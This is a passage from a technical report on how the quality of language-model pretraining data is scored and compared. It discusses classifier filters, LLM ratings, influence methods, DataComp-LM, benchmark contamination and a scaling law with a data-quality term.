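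Accuracy on the science questions generally rose as the filter tightened, but ARC-Easy was the only reference set that the models kept getting better at predicting. With the mathematical set, accuracy dipped at the strictest setting.

The explanation lies in what a classifier computes. If it has learned to tell the two collections apart as well as possible, its score for a page is:

s = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

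Here p(good) is how common that kind of page is in the reference set, and p(web) is how common it is on the web. A score of 0.75 means that such pages are three times as common in the reference set as on the web, not that the page has a 75 per cent chance of being good.

One kind of page might make up 2 per cent of both the reference set and the web, so it scores 0.5. Another might make up 0.3 per cent of the reference set but only 0.01 per cent of the web, so it scores 0.97. A strict filter keeps only the second kind, although the first is nearly seven times as common in the reference set, which the filtered text is supposed to resemble.

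Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by scoring KnowledgePile with its own classifier and dividing it into tenths. Stricter filtering kept improving the models' predictions of the top-scoring tenth but made their predictions of the bottom tenth much worse. The filter had selected text like the part of KnowledgePile that least resembles the rest of the web. That part also happened to suit the test. Further training on the top tenth improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy accuracy, while the same amount of training on the whole set did not.

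They also tried importance sampling, which does aim to match the reference set. With OpenOrca as the target, the resulting models predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selections, but scored lower on the science questions. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument, since the models that imitated the trusted text more closely did worse. Importance sampling did better than the classifier on the questions only when the questions themselves were the target.

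The models are small, and most of the evidence comes from one test, chosen because models this small do better than random guessing on it. Larger models might behave differently, although the formula for the score doesn't depend on model size.

### Ratings by a language model

A developer who has a language model rate documents writes down the criterion for quality, rather than leaving it implicit in examples as with a classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 rated about 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Rating billions of pages this way would cost too much, so a small model was trained to predict Llama 3's rating from a page's embedding. Su and colleagues count pages with a predicted rating of 3 or more as high quality.

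Quality ratings vary with the large model that produces them. Su and colleagues had two other large models, from Mistral and NVIDIA, rate the same 460,000 pages, and trained a small model on each set of ratings. One small model marked 9 per cent of the tokens in a web collection as high quality, and the other marked 14 per cent.

Zhuang and colleagues wrote four separate scales, for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. On the professionalism scale, a nursery rhyme earns one point and a patent can earn five. Llama 3.3 rated the documents, because in a trial on 1,000 documents its ratings were the closest to GPT-4's. Small models then learned to reproduce Llama's ratings, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 87 to 92 per cent. The F1 scores measure how closely the small models match Llama, so they don't show whether professionalism,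 for example, is a useful guide to choosing training text.

QuRating asks a language model to compare texts instead of grading them. The model reads two passages and picks the better one on a criterion such as writing style or educational value. From many such choices, a formula gives each passage a score:

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point means that the model would pick A about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score would change none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no score that means "good enough".

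*Edu-QuRating* (2026) applies a scorer of this type to 322 million documents. It scores each document in chunks of 512 tokens, averages the chunk scores, and keeps documents that are above the median for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. The median is that of the collection being filtered, so a lesson plan that passes in a poor collection could fail in a better one.

### How far the scores agree

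Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers over one snapshot of the web. Together the classifiers rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but only 10.1 per cent of those were selected by both. FineWeb-Edu alone selected 35.4 per cent and DCLM alone 54.4 per cent. Su and colleagues then used each classifier to select text from 13 snapshots and trained a model of 8 billion parameters on each selection. Over ten tests, the model trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection averaged 59.0 per cent and the one trained on the DCLM selection averaged 58.4 per cent. Two classifiers can therefore select mostly different pages and be about equally useful for training.

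*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared twelve classifiers on 462,494 documents by rank correlation. This is 1 if two scores put documents in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Several of the quality classifiers broadly agreed, but DCLM and a quality classifier from NVIDIA had a correlation of −0.459. Language probably explains part of this disagreement. About half of the websites in the sample were not in English, and both classifiers were trained on English text. DCLM gave the non-English sites much higher scores than the English ones, while NVIDIA's classifier gave them lower scores.

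Reflection AI compared classifiers with human judgement on a small set of difficult pages that staff had picked to expose mistakes, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured how often each classifier scored a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one, so a coin toss would get 0.50. DCLM got 0.65, FineWeb-Edu 0.52 and the company's own classifier 0.91. The comparison favours Reflection AI's classifier because it had learned from a language-model judge checked against the same pages.

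Quality measures also disagree on text that is much more uniform than web pages. *Less is More* (2026) applied several measures to 10,000 abstracts of scientific papers. The highest correlation between any two of the main measures was 0.518, and one measure was almost unrelated to all the others.

### Combining scores

If each score captures something different, a combination might work better than any single score. Meta-rater finds the combination by experiment. It assigns random weights to the 25 scores, selects the documents with the highest weighted totals, trains a very small model on them and records the model's loss on held-out text. After a few hundred rounds, it fits a statistical model that predicts the loss from the weights. It then searches a much larger set of weightings for those with the lowest predicted loss.

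The table gives average accuracy for models of 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens unless it states otherwise.

| How the text was selected | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 41.53 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 43.15 |
| At random | 43.78 |
| Predicted influence on a model | 43.79 |
| Resemblance to books | 44.50 |
| All 25 scores, equal weights | 44.65 |
| At random, 60 billion tokens | 45.70 |
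| FineWeb-Edu rating | 45.76 |
| QuRating, educational value | 46.16 |
| All 25 scores, Meta-rater weights | 47.01 |

The combination gained 3.23 points over random selection but only 0.85 over the best single score. It also beat random selection in larger models, by 1.73 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 3.12 at 7.2 billion. An unweighted average of the 25 scores did worse than the educational rating alone, so most of the benefit came from the weights.

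The weights are hard to interpret. QuRating's educational value received the largest weight, 5.64 per cent, and the share of words without letters tied for second place with the FineWeb-Edu rating. Writing style received 0.05 per cent, yet selecting by writing style alone had beaten random selection by 2.05 points. Its weight may be low because it overlaps with other scores in the set. The weights also come from the loss on one held-out collection, so a different collection could give different weights.

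Scoring took about 1.4 times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scoring and training together therefore used more compute than training on twice as many random tokens would have, though the resulting model was better. Scoring adds proportionally less compute for larger models, because a developer can reuse the scores. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, it came to 17 per cent of the training compute.

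### Estimating a document's influence

All the scores so far, except predicted influence, rate a document by its text. Influence methods estimate how training on the document changes the model. This could be measured directly by training one model with the document and one without it, then comparing their losses on a target task. But a billion documents would need a billion extra training runs, and the effect of a single page would usually be smaller than the random variation between runs.

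Influence functions, a tool from statistics, replace the extra runs with a calculation on one trained model. For a document z and a target task T, the estimated change in the target loss from giving z slightly more weight in training is:

change in loss on T ≈ −g(T) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

The term g(z) is a gradient, a list of how fast the loss on the document changes as each parameter changes. The term g(T) is the gradient for the target task. If the two gradients point in similar directions, adjustments that help with the document also tend to help with the task, and the estimated loss falls. H is a table of second derivatives that corrects for how the parameters affect one another.

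For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute or store, so practical versions use rough substitutes. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models normally stop well before that point. It further assumes that the change in weight is small, but a filter removes whole documents by the billion.

Data Shapley adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A document's value is the average improvement it brings when added to the training set, across every possible order of adding the documents. The value therefore depends on what else is in the set. If two documents are identical and the second copy adds nothing, each gets half the credit. Exact calculation is infeasible because even twenty documents form over a million subsets, each of which needs its own training run.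 Researchers therefore sample a small number of orders and use models that take little compute to train.

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, a study from Google DeepMind, trained a model to predict the value of any document directly. Their method alternates between two kinds of training:

1. The DataRater, a model of 50 million parameters, scores a batch of documents. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
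2. A language model of 400 million parameters trains on the batch, and documents with larger weights affect it more.
3. The method measures the language model's loss on held-out text and calculates backwards, through the training steps, how each of the DataRater's parameters affected that loss. It then adjusts them to lower it.

Following the calculation through a full training run would take far too much memory, so Calian and colleagues followed it through only two steps. Up to eight steps gave very similar results. They also averaged over eight language models to reduce noise.

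Once trained, the DataRater discards the lowest-scoring documents in each batch. On the less carefully cleaned datasets, a billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data needed up to 46.6 per cent less compute to match the performance of an unfiltered run. This figure includes the compute used for scoring but not for training the DataRater, which took 58.4 per cent of the compute needed to train one such model. A developer would therefore have to train at least two such models to save compute overall. On C4, which its makers had already filtered strictly, the gains were minor, and on some tests the filtered run never matched the unfiltered one.

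Every influence estimate needs a target. Engstrom and colleagues' method selected the garbled sofa advertisement using reading questions as the target, and with other questions it would have selected other pages. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a comparison of 18 quality measures for fine-tuning data, leaves out methods of this kind because they need a lot of computation and presuppose a known target task. Calian and colleagues avoided choosing a task by using held-out text from the dataset they were filtering, but that text is still a target. A DataRater trained this way gives high scores to whatever helps a model predict the rest of that dataset, including any faults common throughout it.

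### Does a score that works need a theory?

A developer might argue that no one has to know what a filter's score measures if models trained on the filtered text are better. Reflection AI takes roughly this approach. It judges classifiers mainly by training models on the text they score highly, and uses agreement with human or machine judgement as a cheaper check. In the training test, models trained on text chosen by its classifier reached the same loss on general web text as those trained on text chosen by DCLM's, with 1.35 times less compute. That is a good enough reason for a company with its own data, budget and goals to use the classifier.

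Problems arise when someone else relies on the score. DataPrep-Bench tested whether quality measures could predict which datasets would improve three models in six subjects. None of the 17 existing measures was reliable in every subject. Some correlated positively with improvement in some subjects and negatively in others, where a developer who followed them would have picked worse data. A new measure proposed in the same paper did best in four of the six subjects, but it works by comparing each dataset with examples from the subject. With only 8 to 14 datasets per subject, the individual results are rough.

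A common unit would also need a way to convert one score into another. A formula can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because the warmer of two rooms always has the higher number on both scales. No formula can convert DCLM scores to FineWeb-Edu ratings, because the two rank the same pages in different orders. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, combines seven properties, four of them double-weighted, into a score from 0 to 132 and describes the result as a "convenience ranking". Rescaling a 90 on that scale would not produce an equivalent score on a scale from 0 to 5.

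Reflection AI's factor of 1.35 is closer to a common unit, because compute means the same thing to every developer. But it came from training models on whole selections of text, and it could not have been calculated from a score for a single page.

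## Judging a dataset by training a model on it

Reflection AI got its factor of 1.35 from a controlled training run, the most direct test of a dataset. The tester trains two models with the same design and compute, differing only in their training text, and gives both the same tests. If one does clearly better, the text is the most likely reason.

The result is a difference in test scores, and three points on a science exam may be much harder to gain than three points on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting such differences into compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match an improvement made by other means. They designed it for improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use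 a calculator, but it also works for datasets:

1. Train a model on a reference dataset with compute C and record its score.
2. Train a model on the new dataset, also with compute C, and record its score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the reference dataset would give the second score.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 50 per cent when trained on the reference dataset and 55 per cent when trained on the new one. If reaching 55 per cent with the reference dataset would take 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the gain is 2.5. Step 3 requires reference runs at several budgets because a single run doesn't show how the score rises with compute. The definition also assumes that every run splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens.

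The gain applies only to the test, model family and scale used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that further training on carefully cleaned scientific text gives a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and more than 67 on mathematics tests.

### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* set up a public contest in 2024 in which entrants compete on data alone. The organisers extracted 240 trillion tokens from all Common Crawl pages collected before 2023. An entrant picks one of five scales, filters a random part of this pool or mixes in other sources, and trains a model with fixed code and settings. The trained model is scored on 53 tests.

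| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 |

The contest rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. On a test with four options per question, 55 per cent accuracy becomes 100 × (55 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 40. The core score averages the rescaled results from 22 tests that give steady results even for small models, and the extended score averages those from all 53.

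The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own. In one set, they applied different filters to web text that had already passed hand-written rules and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the results.

| Filter | Core score |
|---|---|
| Pages with many links from other pages | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier using embeddings | 27.2 |
| Hand-written rules only | 27.5 |
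| A language model's opinion of whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity under a small model | 29.0 |
| A small model's confidence in its best guesses | 29.2 |
| Classifier using words and word pairs | 30.2 |

The winner was one of the simplest methods, but its success depended heavily on its examples of good text. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the pages it selected had a core score of 41.0 when the examples were chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations, 37.5 when they were a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10 per cent of pages also worked better than keeping 15 or 20 per cent.

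Another experiment showed that the same additions can help one dataset and harm another. It added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to web text, which is a common practice. This improved models trained on three weaker web datasets but lowered the core score for the contest's own filtered text from 31.1 to 29.9.

The filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 0.14 trillion of them had a core score of 44.1, while the same design trained on 0.28 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. The first model used half the compute and also scored higher on MMLU and the extended set, so the compute-equivalent gain of DCLM-Baseline over FineWeb-Edu on these tests is around 2 or more.

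### The comparison with Llama 3

The best-known figure in *DataComp-LM* is larger. Its 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. The formula C = 6ND confirms the ratio:

DCLM model: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

| Model | MMLU | Core | Extended |
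|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM model | 63.7 | 57.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 |

Llama 3 8B is slightly ahead of the DCLM model on all three measures. More importantly, the comparison was not controlled, because two organisations trained different designs with different settings and aims. The 53 tests mostly measure understanding of English, but Meta also trained its model on other languages and on code, and the DCLM models are weaker at code and mathematics. The DCLM team also trained the last stage of its model twice and averaged the parameters of the two results, a technique unrelated to the text.

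The largest distortion probably comes from the length of Meta's training run. Llama 3 8B saw 1,875 tokens per parameter, whereas about 20 would have been near the most efficient ratio. Developers often train small models for this long because a small model takes less compute to use afterwards. If both models had trained on the same text, the scaling law with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues would predict a loss of 2.06 for the DCLM model and 2.02 for Llama 3 8B. With the most efficient division between parameters and tokens, a developer could reach 2.06 with 5.2 × 10²² FLOP and 2.02 with 1.3 × 10²³, which is 2.5 times as much. On this estimate, the better text and every other difference between the models together made up for about 2.5 times as much compute, and the rest of the 6.6-fold difference in compute reflects Meta's choice of a small model. The 2.5 is approximate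 too, because the constants come from different text and much shorter runs.

### Rankings from small models

Few developers can afford full-size runs to choose between datasets, so they train small models and hope that the dataset that does best at small scale will also do best at full scale. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how often small models pick the same winner as larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three runs for each combination, or 1,050 models. Each completed run used 100 tokens per parameter. They ranked the datasets by the largest models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

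Training models of 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80 per cent of pairs, using about 2 per cent of the compute of the largest runs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong, compared with about 150 expected from random guessing. A developer loses little by choosing wrongly between two nearly equal datasets, but 80 per cent accuracy is too low to certify one dataset as better than another. Eight methods that extrapolated from curves fitted to the results of several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

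Other evidence is more favourable to ranking datasets with small models. For ten ways of preparing data, *DataComp-LM* found a correlation of 0.84 between the scores of models with 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and of 0.98 between those with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. *FLUX* (2026) introduces a dataset of the same name and compares it with DCLM and FineWeb, using the same number of tokens for each. FLUX had the highest average score over nine tests, followed by DCLM and then FineWeb, at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. However, FLUX and DCLM swapped places on three of the nine tests between 530 million and 1 billion parameters, so the ranking by average score can stay the same while rankings for particular abilities change.

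Some reversals in ranking are too large to dismiss as chance. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained for different numbers of passes over a small Wikipedia-derived dataset. At 35 million parameters, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24, but at 80 million, 24 passes gave the lower loss by 0.139, which is a large difference. Larger models can memorise more, which is one reason rankings change with the training budget.

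### Training settings

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a fixed training recipe, which looks like the fairest way to compare datasets, can be unfair because it may suit one dataset better than another. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM gave better loss and test accuracy at one common learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, but the stricter version gave better results on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

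An approximation for a single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, g(D) the gradient for the training text and g(V) the gradient for the held-out text, then:

change in held-out loss ≈ −η · g(V) · g(D) + ½η² · g(D) · H · g(D)

The first term measures how well the two gradients match, and H is again a table of second derivatives. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate η, so the first term determines the ranking when η is very small. At higher rates, a dataset with a better first term can rank lower because its second term is worse.

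Developers tune their training settings to their data before a large run, so Wang and colleagues propose comparing datasets with each at its own best settings. This takes many more runs, so they suggest instead training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, cutting the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raised the rank correlation between the small models and tuned models of 1 billion parameters to above 0.95. The result is promising, but they ranked the datasets by loss on one held-out collection, the Pile, which favors datasets that resemble it. *DataComp-LM*, by contrast, reports that improvements from data were largely independent of the training settings. Both findings can be true if settings matter mainly when comparing datasets that perform similarly, such as two versions of DCLM.

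### Cost and random variation

Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, which took about 820,000 chip-hours on H100s. The largest models used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, and Meta used over 50,000 times that much to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At the speed of the largest DCLM contest runs, a training run the size of Llama 3's would take about 25 million chip-hours, and a controlled comparison of datasets needs at least two runs.

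Two runs would still not be enough, because results vary even between runs on the same dataset. Each run starts from random parameters and reads the documents in random order. For some datasets, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between runs of 1-billion-parameter models on most of the tests. With a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8, so a three-point lead on one test could easily be luck. Three runs per dataset would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1.6. Averages over many tests vary less, but the gaps between good datasets are often small. For example, FLUX beat DCLM by 1.1 points on average at both 530 million and 1 billion parameters.

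The choice of documents adds more variation, which Xie warned about. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports drawing three random samples of FineWeb-Edu and training a model on each. The standard deviation of the average test score was 0.26 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.45 at 3.3 billion.

Scores even change between the last few saved copies of a single model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a range of 1.7 points on one science test across the final 30 copies from a training run with 1 billion parameters. They rate a test by dividing its signal by its noise:

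signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained on different datasets

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last saved copies of one model

A test's signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often results from small models identified the right dataset, while signal and noise separately predicted little. Testers can improve the ratio by averaging the scores of several saved copies of a model. They can also record the probability a model assigns to the right answer instead of counting right answers. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues identified the better dataset in more than 80 per cent of pairs on MMLU and several other tests, using 0.01 per cent of the largest runs' compute. Two coding tests that had been useless for small models became informative, though two mathematics tests did not. Testers can therefore reduce some of the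 random variation with more runs and better measures.

### The choice of tests

Training more models can't settle which tests to use. The most thorough evidence comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study that trained more than 500 models, 53 for each dataset, using from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP per model. The researchers selected web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests. They compared 10 million pages with the questions directly, trained a classifier to predict the results, and used it to keep the top 10 per cent of tokens from the whole pool.

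To reach the same average on the ten tests, models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 1.8 times as much compute as models trained on this selection, and models trained on the unfiltered pool needed 4.7 times as much. The advantage varied widely between tests. In a second pool of web text, the gain over unfiltered text was 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, and 10.4 on ARC-Easy, the school science questions. The researchers also tested the models on 39 other tasks. The table gives the results for models of 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the first pool.

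| Training text | The ten standard tests | The 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selected to resemble the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Selected to resemble the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The first dataset beats DCLM-Baseline on the ten tests and loses to it on the other 39. Its compute-equivalent gain over DCLM-Baseline is therefore above 1 on the ten tests and below 1 on the rest, even though all the runs were controlled and used the same amount of compute.

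The same problem affects comparisons between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. DCLM did far better in the contest's own tests, with a core score of 48.9 against 41.9 after 0.28 trillion tokens. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, models of 3.3 billion parameters trained on random samples of the two datasets scored 62.91 and 62.85, a gap well within the noise. Su and colleagues found a slight advantage for text chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier. These studies also differ in model size and in how they prepared the text, but each followed a controlled procedure, and a reader who saw only one would reach a conclusion that depended on which one it was.

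### Text that resembles the tests

Developers who keep revising a filter until test scores rise end up choosing text that looks like the tests, whether or not they mean to. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, measures this tendency. The team wrote out 35 questions from three tests, with their answers, as separate documents and hid them among 99,965 web pages. Four quality classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from a set of school mathematics problems in the top 5 per cent. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the test questions high. The team's own classifier, trained on ratings of general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, did not rank them especially high.

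Exam questions with worked answers may be good training text, so this preference is a fault only when the training text includes questions from the test itself. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score well by remembering answers. If a filter keeps only the top 5 per cent of text and a leaked test page is in it, the page becomes 20 times as common in the filtered text as it was before. The Gaperon team found exact matches for 24 per cent of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which the DCLM classifier had filtered, and for 1 per cent in the training data of OLMo 2's predecessor. Some matches are false alarms, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places.

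It is less clear how much contamination raises scores. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but models trained on other data also did better on them, including a Gaperon model with the same 6.2-point gap. The matched questions may have leaked into every developer's data, or they may be easier. *DataComp-LM* reports a more direct test. The team deleted text from DCLM-Baseline that matched MMLU questions and their answer options, then trained a new model on the remaining data. It scored 52.7 on MMLU, slightly above the original model's 51.8. Copied questions therefore probably don't explain DCLM's lead on that test, though this kind of matching misses reworded copies.

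Deliberately training a model on test data can greatly raise its scores. The Gaperon team continued training its models on text that included the tests. The 24-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 79.8 on MMLU, compared with 52.2 for the version trained without the tests. The training also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on an unseen healthcare test from 39.4 to as much as 56.3, so a new test doesn't always expose contamination. Another language model judged the contaminated models' stories to be somewhat less coherent and original.

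A common standard would make contamination more tempting. *Gaperon* models the choice as a game between developers and concludes that they gain little from removing contamination as long as mild cases are hard to detect and test scores bring more recognition than good writing. The team chose not to clean its own data for this reason. A standard measure of data quality would need tests that developers could not see in advance, and someone would have to keep replacing them as they leaked.

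### Datasets that outsiders cannot see

With enough runs, a controlled comparison can establish that one dataset gives better results than another for a given design, budget, group of settings and set of tests. The tester needs both datasets, but outsiders usually have only the finished frontier model, whose scores reflect its design, settings, compute and post-training as well as its training text. The comparison with Llama 3 8B shows how far these other factors can distort an estimate, even when the number of parameters and tokens is public.

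A developer could run the comparison privately and publish the compute-equivalent gain, but outsiders could not check it. The number would also mean little unless the developer named the reference dataset, since the Apple selection gained 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline but 4.7 over unfiltered text.

An inspector with access to a sample of a developer's data could train a model of 1.4 billion parameters on it, train another on DCLM-Baseline, and compare the two. This would take about 480 chip-hours, or a few times that with repeated runs. But the result would apply to small models, and the Apple study found that how strictly to filter depends on the amount of training compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best choice was to keep the top 3 per cent of the text, and the trend suggested keeping 30 per cent at 10²³. A frontier developer who had correctly kept more of the web for a very large run could therefore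 score worse in this test than one who had filtered too strictly.

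## Data quality as a term in scaling laws

The inspector's small test runs would be more useful if a formula could extend their results to a frontier developer's scale. The basic scaling law can't do this for two different datasets, because it has no term for quality. In October 2025, Anirudh Subramanyam, Yuxin Chen and Robert Grossman of the University of Chicago proposed adding one number to the law to represent data quality.

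### The Q law

Their paper, *Scaling Laws Revisited*, adds a quality parameter Q to the data term:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(Dᵇ × Qᵍ)

Q is above 0 and at most 1. When Q is 1, the formula reduces to the basic law. A lower Q raises the predicted loss, as fewer tokens would, and the exponent g determines by how much.

The paper defines Q in two ways. The simpler definition is the share of the data that is not corrupt, so a dataset with a tenth of its documents corrupted has a Q of 0.9. The more general definition is Q = e^−Δ, where Δ is a deficiency score that is 0 for perfect data and has no upper limit.

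To estimate the exponents, the Chicago team damaged text from C4 by replacing half the tokens in some documents with random ones. When they damaged a quarter of the documents, Q was 0.75. They trained a small model on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of Q from 1 to 0.5, with three runs for each combination. The best fit had B = 1,441.5, b = 0.396, g = 0.401 and E = 3.439. All 63 runs used the same model size, so this E includes A/Nᵃ, and the experiment can't show whether quality matters more at some model sizes than at others.

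Two datasets have the same predicted loss when Dᵇ × Qᵍ is the same for both. D tokens of quality Q are therefore worth D × Q^(g/b) clean ones. This is their effective data, the number of fresh reference-quality tokens that would produce the same loss. For 10 billion tokens with a Q of 0.5:

10 billion × 0.5^(0.401/0.396) ≈ 5.0 billion

The undamaged documents alone hold 5 billion tokens, so on this estimate the damaged ones add nothing, although half their tokens are still genuine.

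In this experiment, effective data falls almost in proportion to quality, because its exponent is g/b, which is 1.01. The paper infers from a g well below 1 that effective data falls more slowly than quality, but that is true only of its other experiment, on English-to-German translation, where g/b was 0.69 and a half-damaged dataset was worth 62 per cent of a clean one.

The paper also lists the loss of every run, so readers can check the formula against it. The table shows how much the loss rose when Q fell from 1 to 0.5.

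| Training tokens | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.310 | 0.298 |
| 1 billion | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| 10 billion | 0.050 | 0.087 |

The law fits the two smaller datasets well, but at 10 billion tokens the damage was about 1.7 times the prediction. Compared with the clean runs, the half-damaged set of 10 billion tokens was as useful as 3 to 4 billion clean tokens, not 5 billion. This may be because corruption also raises E, which the law treats as fixed. The error is large for a formula meant to extrapolate to trillions of tokens.

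### From injected noise to web text

The Chicago team knew Q because they added the noise themselves. Nobody knows what share of a web crawl is corrupt, or what would count as corrupt. The team also had to assume that the undamaged C4 had a Q of 1. C4 is web text with faults of its own, so a stricter standard would lower its Q and every other Q in the experiment.

Different faults also do different amounts of harm. According to the theory in the paper, flipping 10 per cent of the labels in a yes-or-no classification task leaves (1 − 0.2)², or 64 per cent, of the effective data. Damaging 10 per cent of the documents in the language experiment leaves about 90 per cent. The faults of web pages, such as adverts, menus, cookie notices and padding, do not resemble flipped labels or random tokens. The team checked that their noise changed the meaning of documents by comparing embeddings before and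 after the damage, but this check does not measure how much harm web-page faults do.

For real data, the paper recommends choosing a trusted reference set and some measures of deficiency, then taking a weighted sum of those measures to get Δ. Suppose a dataset scores 0.2 for noise and 0.5 for repetition. With both weights at 1, Δ is 0.7 and Q is 0.50. An analyst who thinks repetition matters a fifth as much as noise would set its weight to 0.2 and get a Δ of 0.3 and a Q of 0.74. Under the fitted law, 10 billion tokens of this dataset are equivalent to 5.0 billion clean tokens with the first weights and 7.4 billion with the second. A trial training run could show which weights predict loss better, but Q would then be a summary of training results and could no longer be measured beforehand.

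The two definitions of Q also give different results when datasets are combined. Deficiency scores add up across independent datasets, so merging two datasets that each have a Q of 0.9 gives one with a Q of 0.81. If Q is defined by the corruption rate, the merged dataset would still have a Q of 0.9.

The exponent g also depends on the learning rate. It was about 0.39 at two ordinary rates, 0.18 at a rate high enough to make training unstable, and 0.04 at a rate so low that the model learned little. A competent developer would avoid the last two rates, so this variation matters less than the difference between language modelling (0.40) and translation (0.17).

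### Repeated data

The Q law also applies the same discount to a token however many times the model has already trained on it. This matters for filtering, which raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so a long training run has to repeat the same text several times.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the value of repeated text by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four epochs, or full passes over the data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for one epoch.

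With more repetition, the benefit shrank. Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat keeps a fixed fraction of the value of the one before, which leads to this formula for effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at 15.4. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of training tokens, counting repeats. As R grows, D′ approaches U × (1 + R*), so even endless repetition of a dataset is worth no more than 16.4 times its size in new text.

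Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of web text and a filter that keeps the best 1 trillion. A run of 20 trillion tokens would go over the filtered text 20 times (R = 19) or the whole pool twice (R = 1). In trillions of tokens:

Filtered: 1 + 1 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−19/15.4)) = 11.9

Unfiltered: 10 + 10 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−1/15.4)) = 19.7

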